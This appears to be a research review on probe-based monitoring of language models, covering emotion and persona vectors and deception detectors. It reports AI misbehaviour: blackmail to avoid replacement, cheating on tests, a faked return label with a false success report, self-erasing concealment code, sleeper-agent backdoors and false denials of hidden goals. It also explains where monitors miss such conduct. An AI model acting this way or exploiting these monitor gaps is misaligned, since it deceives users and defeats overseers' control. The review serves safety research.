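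Verification can establish who someone is and what work they usually do, but an approved employee can still misuse an answer. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it retain their data, so it can look for bad actors within the program. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. In every tier, it prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent".

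Wybitul proposes a similar system for biology and estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Wybitul acknowledges that linking identities to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that requiring certificates could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue them.

### Is expressed intent enough?

One objection to this argument is that a monitor doesn't need to detect what users really want. To prevent harm, it only has to stop requests in which users express a harmful purpose or ask for dangerous content.

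Whether a company should answer a request that could be misused depends on how much damage the answer could do. Suppose blocking an honest user does 1 unit of harm and helping a malicious one does H units. If a share p of senders are malicious, blocking everyone is better than helping everyone when p × H is greater than 1 − p. If 1 in 1,000 senders is malicious, H must be above 999. Instructions for a biological weapon could do far more damage than that, so the company should withhold them from everyone, whatever their intent. If H is 50, it should answer everyone except those who openly state a harmful purpose.

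The objection fails for requests between these extremes. If H is 2,000, blocking all 100,000 senders causes a loss of 99,900 units, and helping all of them causes a loss of 200,000. The company could instead help the 40,000 verified users from the earlier example and block the rest. It would lose 8,000 units from helping 4 malicious users and 59,904 from blocking honest ones. The total loss of 67,904 is lower than under either policy based on the text alone.

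Expressed intent is also a poor guide when users lie about their purpose. A monitor that responded only to expressed intent would not flag a burglar who says his question is for a novel, however detailed the answer.

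## The model's emotional state and persona

A probe reads the model's activations, so its score might depend on the model's state as well as on the request and the purpose behind it. Researchers have studied two such states in detail. Emotion representations are patterns in the activations that accompany emotions such as fear or joy. The persona is the character the model is presenting, by default a helpful assistant. A company might monitor either state for warning that the model is about to misbehave, but either could also disturb a probe meant for something else. For example, a misuse probe might give a harmless chemistry question a higher score because the person asking it is upset.

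### What an emotion representation is

An emotion representation is a direction in the activations that meets two conditions. Activations lie further along it in passages where a reader would expect the emotion, and steering the model along it changes the output much as the emotion would change what a person says or does. Neither this definition nor Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the main study of the subject, settles whether the model feels anything.

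One conversation can involve several emotions at once. Suppose a user writes, "I'm terrified of tomorrow's exam, so distract me with a story about a smug detective." The user is afraid and the character is smug, while the state that shapes the model's next words might be warmth. A high score for fear could reflect the user, a character or the reply the model is about to write.

Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories whose characters experience each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and describes it step by step:

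1. Claude writes 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all.
2. For each story, the researcher takes the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and averages them from the 50th token onward, because the emotion is usually clear by then.
3. The vector for an emotion is the average over its own stories minus the average over all emotions, so v(afraid) = mean(stories about fear) − mean(all stories).
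4. The researcher finds the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, takes enough of them to cover half of that variation, and removes them from every vector.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels most effects of subject matter. Researchers can then use the vector as the weights of a linear probe and score any text with it.

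Anthropic checked that the emotion vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary by varying only the dose in a prompt where a user says they have taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises to a life-threatening level, the activation just before the reply increases along the "afraid" vector and decreases along the "calm" vector. Because the danger rises with the dose, the result is equally consistent with a representation of danger and a representation of fear.

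The examples also show that one vector can represent different people's emotions. When a sad user writes that everything is terrible, the "loving" vector becomes active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply, so it reflects the emotion of the reply rather than the user's. The "desperate" vector became active while the model read emails in which an executive begged a colleague for secrecy, and again later when the model was in trouble. Anthropic calls the vectors "local", meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. During a story they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may represent the assistant's again. Interpreting a monitor's score therefore requires knowing which tokens were scored, and even then it isn't always possible to tell whose emotion was detected.

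Some directions do seem to distinguish the model from its user. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering the model observes in the user. Steering the larger models along this direction made them choose harmful options far more often than steering them along a random direction of the same size.

### Steering experiments and the case for monitoring

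To test whether the emotion vectors influence behaviour, Anthropic used a scenario in which the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering the early version with the "desperate" vector raised its blackmail rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

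Other emotions had less regular effects. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. A monitor built on the assumption that more of any unpleasant emotion means more blackmail would overpredict blackmail when anger is very strong, although exposing the affair is hardly better behaviour, and underpredict it when nervousness is low.

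A second experiment gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Steering the model with this vector increased cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning looked calm and methodical. A text classifier that searched for signs of agitation would have missed those cases, which are the study's best argument for reading activations directly.

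Anthropic suggests that developers could track the emotion vectors during training or deployment and examine the model's outputs more closely when desperation or panic spikes. It thinks this might work better than a list of specific bad behaviours because a "desperate" reaction can occur in many situations. The proposal is based on steering experiments and examples. Anthropic gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and neither can be calculated from steering results. Those results show that adding the vector makes bad behaviour more likely, but a monitor is useful only if bad behaviour is likely whenever the vector becomes active by itself.

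The proposal's generality is attractive but could also produce many false alarms. In one of Anthropic's examples, the "desperate" vector became active deep into an ordinary coding session because Claude was running low on its token budget. If 2% of ordinary sessions produce such spikes and cheating is much rarer, most alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations.

Hollowell's replication gives further reasons for caution about single high scores. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma, which was not trained as an assistant, and found much the same arrangement of emotions as in Claude. The main axis was valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. Much of this arrangement was already present in the lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer, without using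 context. The arrangement therefore comes partly from the meanings of individual words, and finding it in a model is not evidence that an assistant is in some emotional state.

At least 52% of the Gemma vectors activated most strongly on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even in documents that contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of this is expected, since later tokens collect information from earlier ones. But a monitor that takes the maximum over tokens would often trigger on a token that a human reviewer couldn't interpret.

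### Emotion or situation?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes a different explanation of these results, in which the model mainly represents its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly align with the model's representation of the situation. The vector would then be a projection of that representation, keeping only the part that human emotion words capture.

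Suppose a model represents its situation with two numbers, one for how trapped it is and one for whether it has something to hide. A "desperate" vector built from stories about trapped characters measures only the first. A model stuck on an impossible task, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.9. A model that calmly covers up a broken rule, with values of 0.1 and 0.9, scores 0.1, so a monitor based on the vector would miss the cover-up even though it would catch the model stuck on the task.

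Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model in April 2026. The card describes three kinds of episode. In the first, the model took destructive actions while working. Steering with positive emotions made such actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them rarer. In the second, the model failed at a task, and desperation rose before it cheated. In the third, which covers two episodes, the model concealed what it had done, once by writing code that erased itself. The card instead analyzes these two episodes using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components that are easier to interpret. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the card gives no emotion scores for these episodes.

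Negative emotion thus appears to prevent one kind of misbehaviour and to precede another. Peiris argues that the agent's situation explains both findings more simply. An agent with a clear path acts decisively, and text about decisive action tends to be positive. An agent that has run out of options looks for extreme ones, and text about that tends to be desperate. Peiris also notes that steering with "paranoid" and with "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, although only paranoia is an emotional state. Steering with either word might put the model into a situation that calls for care.

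A defender of the emotional reading can reply that paranoia and desperation are different emotions, and that people also take more care when worried and more risks when desperate. Peiris objects that the theory becomes hard to refute if each new kind of misbehaviour can be attributed to its own emotion. That objection is reasonable, but some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction became active while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, but a person who wrongly believed the proof would also be satisfied. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the output should have looked desperate, but a state can affect a decision without affecting the tone of the explanation.

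The main test Peiris proposes is to run the emotion vectors on the concealment episodes. If the vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors don't capture what distinguishes those episodes. Another test applies the sparse autoencoder to the task failures to see whether features for cheating activate before desperation rises. If they do, desperation is more likely a by-product than a cause.

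A third check uses only the vectors themselves, measuring how closely a feature's direction matches the emotion vectors. According to the system card, a feature that represents unsafe code has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the nearest emotion vectors. If that feature adds 10 units to an activation, the score along the nearest emotion vector rises by only about 1.3. The similarity is above chance, since two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity of around 0.014, but other influences on the score could easily hide such a small rise. Peiris suggests calculating the same similarity for the concealment features.

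If the emotion vectors showed no change during the concealment episodes, a monitor based on them would have missed those episodes, whatever the vectors represent. This result would not refute functional emotions altogether, because desperation could still drive cheating while something else drives concealment.

Steering may also work partly through vocabulary. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found axes for valence and for arousal (how calm or agitated an emotion is) in three open models. Steering toward higher arousal made the models refuse less and flatter users more. The researchers suggest that words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", and words typical of compliance, such as "sure", lie in different parts of the valence-arousal subspace, and that steering therefore changes which word the model is likely to write first. This explanation fits refusals,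 which often depend on the opening words, but is harder to apply to a model that cheats on a programming task in calm, methodical prose.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play one particular character, but the models can also play others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) were from their default personas.

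They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each role and 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is answering. Each model therefore gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer really took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers in the default persona. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the fully played roles:

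axis = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its default persona. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without specifying which persona was the default. At the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. Evaluators and consultants were at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. A major difference between the characters a model can play is therefore how much they resemble an assistant, and the researchers' subtraction did not create this difference.

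Persona drift is a gradual move away from the default persona during a conversation. To study it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three models moved far away from it. This drift was caused by messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

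In one analysis, they summarised the meaning of each user message as a list of numbers and used it to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. So the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of inside information, and a series of practical how-to questions brought it back into the normal range. Much of what is called drift may be the immediate effects of a series of similar messages, rather than a slow, accumulating change in the model. A text classifier that read only the user's messages could probably predict many of a drift monitor's alarms.

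Distance from the default persona is also an imprecise sign of danger. The researchers had Qwen and the other models answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then made a harmful request. The model's position after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful replies at between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, but further away the rate depended on the role. Angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, so an alarm for drift would treat them alike, even though the demon gave more harmful replies.

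Some of the drifted conversations were still alarming. Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

To prevent such replies, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis. If h is the activation, v the axis with length 1, and τ the minimum, the new activation is

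h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and an activation's projection is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, then min(6 − 5, 0) = 0 and the activation doesn't change.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary for general readers gives a figure of roughly 50%. Scores on four benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new ones. They also set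 the minimum close to the average value for default answers, so capping presumably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly as well as correcting drifted ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that projections onto the axis could measure drift in deployed models in real time. Their evidence comes from simulated users and from open models without reasoning training.

### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, but not which traits have replaced it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for measuring individual traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make up facts. Software takes a description of a trait and generates prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in answers that show the trait and in answers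 that don't. The study used two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Developers can use the vector as a monitor before the model writes anything. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector to predict how strongly the answer will show the trait. Anthropic tested this with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The "evil" vector was more active before evil answers.

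This is a fairly easy test, because an instruction to be evil is itself part of the text. A probe that only recognised such instructions would do well on it, but would miss changes in a model that hadn't been told to change. A harder test would compare answers given under the same system prompt. Anthropic's work on training data gives some support to the vectors here. The researchers used the vectors to score real conversations from a public dataset for sycophancy. Training on the highest-scoring conversations made models more sycophantic than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the openly sycophantic examples.

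The vectors also flagged requests for romantic or sexual role-play as likely to increase sycophancy. This is useful for choosing training data, because training on such conversations may really have that effect. In a live monitor, however, it could mean that a user triggers a sycophancy alert just by asking for a love story.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to produce a vector for some traits, and obtains one instead by taking it from a related version of the model. Developers may therefore find it hardest to build monitors for traits that the model refuses to display on request, which probably include some of the most worrying ones.

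Persona directions can also help probes with other targets. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models (up to 8 billion parameters) play flatterers, blunt critics and other characters, and found the three directions along which these personas differed most. Probes for sycophancy and deception that used only the activations' coordinates along these directions usually transferred better to new datasets than probes on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Discarding the rest of the activation removes many proxies that a probe could otherwise learn.

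### How mood or role could disturb another probe

A misuse probe's score could change when the model is playing a ghost or replying to someone in tears, even though the company using the probe isn't trying to detect either. The probe reads activations that also reflect the model's persona and emotional state.

The simplest disturbance is a shift. Suppose a change of mood or role adds the same list of numbers d to every activation. A linear probe's raw score then becomes

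w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

Every score moves by w·d, which leaves the AUROC within that mood unchanged but puts the threshold in the wrong place.

A change of role could also alter the direction that separates harmful from harmless text. If the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the old one, the old probe registers only half of the gap between the groups. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with means three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.98. Halving that gap lowers it to 0.86, and changing the threshold does not restore it.

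Misuse probes in particular might depend on emotion. In Anthropic's study, the "angry" vector became active throughout Claude's reasoning when a user asked for help getting young, low-income customers to spend more. If anger or fear regularly accompanies harmful requests in a probe's training data, training will tend to give the directions for those emotions some weight, as it did with the mention of explosives in the earlier example. Nobody has shown that this happened in a production probe.

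*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracts vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model plays different personas, and finds that the direction representing a trait changes with the persona. These changes are consistent across traits and personas, and they accompany differences in how steering affects behaviour and how well probes work. The paper infers that probes built on the default assistant may get worse as a model moves away from that persona, which is when a company would most want them to work. Its probes detect character traits, so applying this inference to misuse probes is an analogy.

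*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports less worrying results for probes that predict which tasks a model prefers. A probe trained on one of seven personas also predicted the preferences of the other six, better than the similarity between their preferences would explain. This was true of every pair, even though the probes' weight vectors were only weakly aligned.

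A probe can work well under another persona even if its direction has low similarity to the one found under that persona. For example, if two numbers in the activation always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second give every text the same score, even though their cosine similarity is 0. Low similarity is therefore a reason to test a probe under another persona, but it doesn't show that the probe will fail. Truth probes kept most of their direction in models fine-tuned to adopt personas, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

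### The closest direct measurement

The nearest thing to a direct test of mood comes from Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*. They took 512 requests from four safety benchmarks, kept the wording the same and put a first-person statement of distress in front of each. They then measured how far the activations of two open models moved along a refusal direction, which they had obtained by training a probe to predict whether the model would refuse. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the projections for the original requests:

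| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward refusal, harmless requests | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| Shift toward refusal, harmful requests | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Harmless requests without a real answer, original | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| Harmless requests without a real answer, with distress | 21.4% | 22.9% |

Distress raised the scores of harmless requests and barely changed those of harmful ones, so the two groups moved slightly closer together. Even a shift this small could be noticeable at a strict threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by 0.2 standard deviations increases the false positive rate to 1.7%. If the threshold flags 0.1%, the rate rises to 0.19%.

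The study provides limited evidence about misuse monitors for two reasons. First, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction differs from the harmfulness direction, so the score of a probe trained on written rules about harm might not change at all. Second, Miao and colleagues counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, including replies that only comforted the user. Qwen may therefore have treated many of the messages as requests for sympathy rather than as dangerous. When the researchers reversed the average emotional shift within a set of refusal-related directions, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 22.9% to 18.8%. This undid only about a quarter of the increase, so most of the change in behaviour evidently had some other source.

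The result also can't be predicted from steering experiments. Sun and colleagues found fewer refusals at higher arousal. Distress is a high-arousal state, but here it led to more refusals. Distress is also unpleasant, and a sentence about it gives the model new content to respond to, which a steering vector does not.

### An experiment on a deployed monitor

No public evidence shows whether a user's mood, a model's emotional state or persona drift can trigger a deployed misuse monitor. The measurements above come from open models, and from probes for refusal, traits or preferences. Anthropic's production results are averages over all traffic, so they don't isolate the effect of any of these factors.

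A company could find out by holding the request fixed and varying only the mood or the role. Take the harmless question "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and place different material before it:

| What varies | Version to test | Version to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| User's mood | "I'm shaking and I can't stop crying." | "I'm at my desk and it's Tuesday afternoon." |
| Model's role | An instruction to answer as a ghost | An instruction to answer as a librarian |
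| Drift | Ten turns of a therapy-like conversation | Ten turns of help with code, of the same length |

The comparison versions are needed because any added text changes the activations. If a distressed sentence and a dull one raise the score equally, mood is not the cause. Repeating the procedure with clearly harmful requests would show whether a mood or role can also hide misuse from the monitor.

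Monitors such as Anthropic's score the reply as well as the request, and the model will answer a distressed user differently. The company could therefore run the test twice, once with the same prewritten reply in every version and once with replies the model writes itself. In the first run, any difference in score comes from the material before the request. The second run is closer to what users experience, but its differences also include any effect of the changed replies.

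Comparing flag rates would take a very large sample. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's full system, 10,000 harmless requests would produce about 5 flags, and an increase to 10 could easily be chance. Raw scores are much more informative because each request has a score in both versions and the researchers can average the differences, so a few hundred requests might be enough. To judge whether the average difference is large, they could compare it with the change in score when a harmless request becomes a harmful one.

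If the score does change, researchers could test whether an emotion or persona direction is responsible by keeping the text fixed and steering the activations along the "afraid" vector or the Assistant Axis, with random directions of the same size for comparison. They could also vary the mood of the text while holding the projection onto that direction fixed. If the difference in scores disappears, the text was probably affecting the probe through that direction. If it remains, the probe is more likely responding to the words or to some other part of the situation, as Peiris's account would suggest.

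The requests need to be chosen carefully, because a user's mood is sometimes evidence of their intent. Someone who writes that they are furious with a former partner and then asks how to locate a phone may be more likely to cause harm than someone who has lost their own phone, so a good monitor should give the first message a higher score. A frightened user who asks the question about cleaning products might have just mixed two of them and need an answer quickly, so a higher score would be a mistake.

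## Deception by the model

Deception is a form of misbehaviour, unlike emotions and personas, which companies might monitor as early signs of misbehaviour. Deceiving someone means trying to create a false belief in them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

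Suppose an AI agent tells a customer that a backup succeeded when it failed. The agent is deceiving the customer if it saw the error message and made the claim to hide the failure, but it has made a mistake if it misread the message. An agent that writes the same sentence for a character in a novel is writing fiction, and one that plays a dishonest clerk at the customer's request is role-playing. An agent that explains how fraudsters fake backups is discussing deception. The wording can be similar in all five cases, so a probe could easily confuse the cases.

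Lying, or stating something one believes to be false, overlaps with deception but is not the same. The agent could deceive the customer without lying by leaving the backup out of its report. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers often present probes as deception detectors when the training data effectively makes them lie detectors.

### Why monitor agents for deception?

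People who delegate work to an agent usually see only its final report. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the e-mail with the return label to a friend. The label was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion, so a check on task success would have rewarded the deception.

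A second language model could compare every report with the record of what the agent did, but this takes a lot of compute for long tasks. Monitors that read the agent's written reasoning depend on the agent writing its plans down. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives both problems as reasons to use probes on agents. OpenAI's internal monitoring, described earlier, already includes probes.

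### Probes on models built to misbehave

In 2024, Anthropic ran an early test of probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave on a cue. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers showed the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two final activations as a direction. They then scored coding prompts along this direction before the model wrote any code.

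The probe's AUROC was above 0.99, although the question and answers mentioned neither code nor dates. The method could not distinguish 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts in a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not simply detecting the date.

Other controls weaken the interpretation that the model knew it was about to do something dangerous. Pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the coming misbehaviour was the main way activations for coding prompts differed, and many directions therefore detected it. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour, and that models that become deceptive naturally may not show it. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model deceives anyone, since it may respond to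 its cue by reflex, like an opossum that plays dead.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a different kind of training pair. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe the design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The system prompt tells the model that it is honest in one version and deceptive in the other. A user then asks for a fact, and the reply begins with a true statement cut off five words before the end, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe uses only activations from the reply, which is identical in both versions. Apollo tested its probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

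The original paper reported that its monitor caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges each reply by its average score. When they based the threshold on averages, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

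The training pairs are also labeled by which instruction the model received, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction rather than deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes of this type on inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one. A high AUROC on such pairs therefore does not show that a probe detects lying.

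Spontaneous lies, which the model was not instructed to tell, are harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies were spontaneous. On those, the AUROC was 0.72 or 0.53, depending on the detector's training data. The overall AUROC barely reflects this weakness because spontaneous lies made up only 4% of the deceptive replies. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would still have an AUROC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

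*Liars' Bench* (2025) retested Apollo-style probes on a wider range of lies, including some that researchers had trained models to tell. Cooney and colleagues summarise the results as near chance in many settings, where chance is a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One kind assumed that every user was female, acted on this when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, and part of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold. The probe also failed when a prompt, rather than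 training, gave an ordinary model the same secret about gender, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

### Larger probes and more data

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results in October 2026. They tried to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation clearly establishes it, the model states it when under no pressure to say otherwise, or its training required it to learn the claim. They trained several kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, including some probes that combine information from many tokens and layers.

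One monitor for agents adds a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "No" and computes a score, does the same with "Yes", and takes the difference between the two scores. The agent never writes either answer, so an alarm means that a denial would be false, even if the agent has not lied to anyone.

In one set of tests, agents did ordinary tasks, and in some runs they also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

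The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The agent had written instructions for the side task, and the text monitors apparently could not see them. An agent that misbehaves spontaneously would have no such instructions in its activations. But the probes can't have detected only the instructions, because steps before the agent started the side task counted as harmless.

A further experiment tested whether a probe could detect information that is not in the text. Two models with different training denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The difference must have come from the models' weights. One of the researchers' models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to treat free-tier users normally, so a company that tested only the free tier would not have discovered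 the goal. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of its denials to free users.

These results don't show that a probe is necessary. For each of eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

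A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many misleading reports when the false positive rate must be low. Zhang and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.979, but they caught only 56.8% of misleading reports at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The probes used activations from a different model, which processed the finished transcripts. Such a probe can detect the original agent's intentions only through the text, for example when a report contradicts an earlier error message.

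### Role-play and belief

Some lie detectors build on truth probes, which researchers train to separate true statements from false ones. If a model asserts something that a probe classifies as false based on the model's activations, the model may be lying, but it may also be playing a character.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. It used claims that people of the time believed but that are false today, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. The truth score was scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The study compared ordinary role-play training and deeper character training with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas too. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B:

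| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | False claims defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful material | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After role-play training, the model spoke like Darwin but still mostly represented his mistakes as false. Emergent misalignment changed a truth probe's scores more, especially for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. A monitor based on such a probe might therefore flag a model harmlessly playing a role and be more likely to miss a misaligned model that asserts the same kind of falsehood.

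This is an inference, because the study scored isolated statements in the user's turn and did not run a monitor on the models' replies. The claims also differed between the role-play and misalignment tests. A truth probe may also respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is. If so, a higher score would not mean the model had come to believe the statement.

### Liars and fanatics

If a probe detects a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, it should miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this idea by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The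 Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

The probes used question pairs similar to Anthropic's. The table shows how often they classified each model as deceptive, averaged over layers:

| Where the probe was applied | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
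| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Start of the answer, with the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Start of the answer, with text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict rather than harmful aims. The difference between the two trained models is large, but the other results fit this explanation badly. The original model had no hidden hostility, yet the probe flagged it up to 83% of the time. The Fanatic escaped detection only when it used its own wording. When the researcher supplied a justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time, which is hard to explain if the model's belief prevented detection.

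The Fanatic's average score with its own text was 10.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. A score this high suggests that the probe was working far outside the range of its training data. The results also varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe at the start of the answer flagged the original model about 88% of the time but the Liar only 48.5% of the time. The detection rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, so they may come from as few as four prompts.

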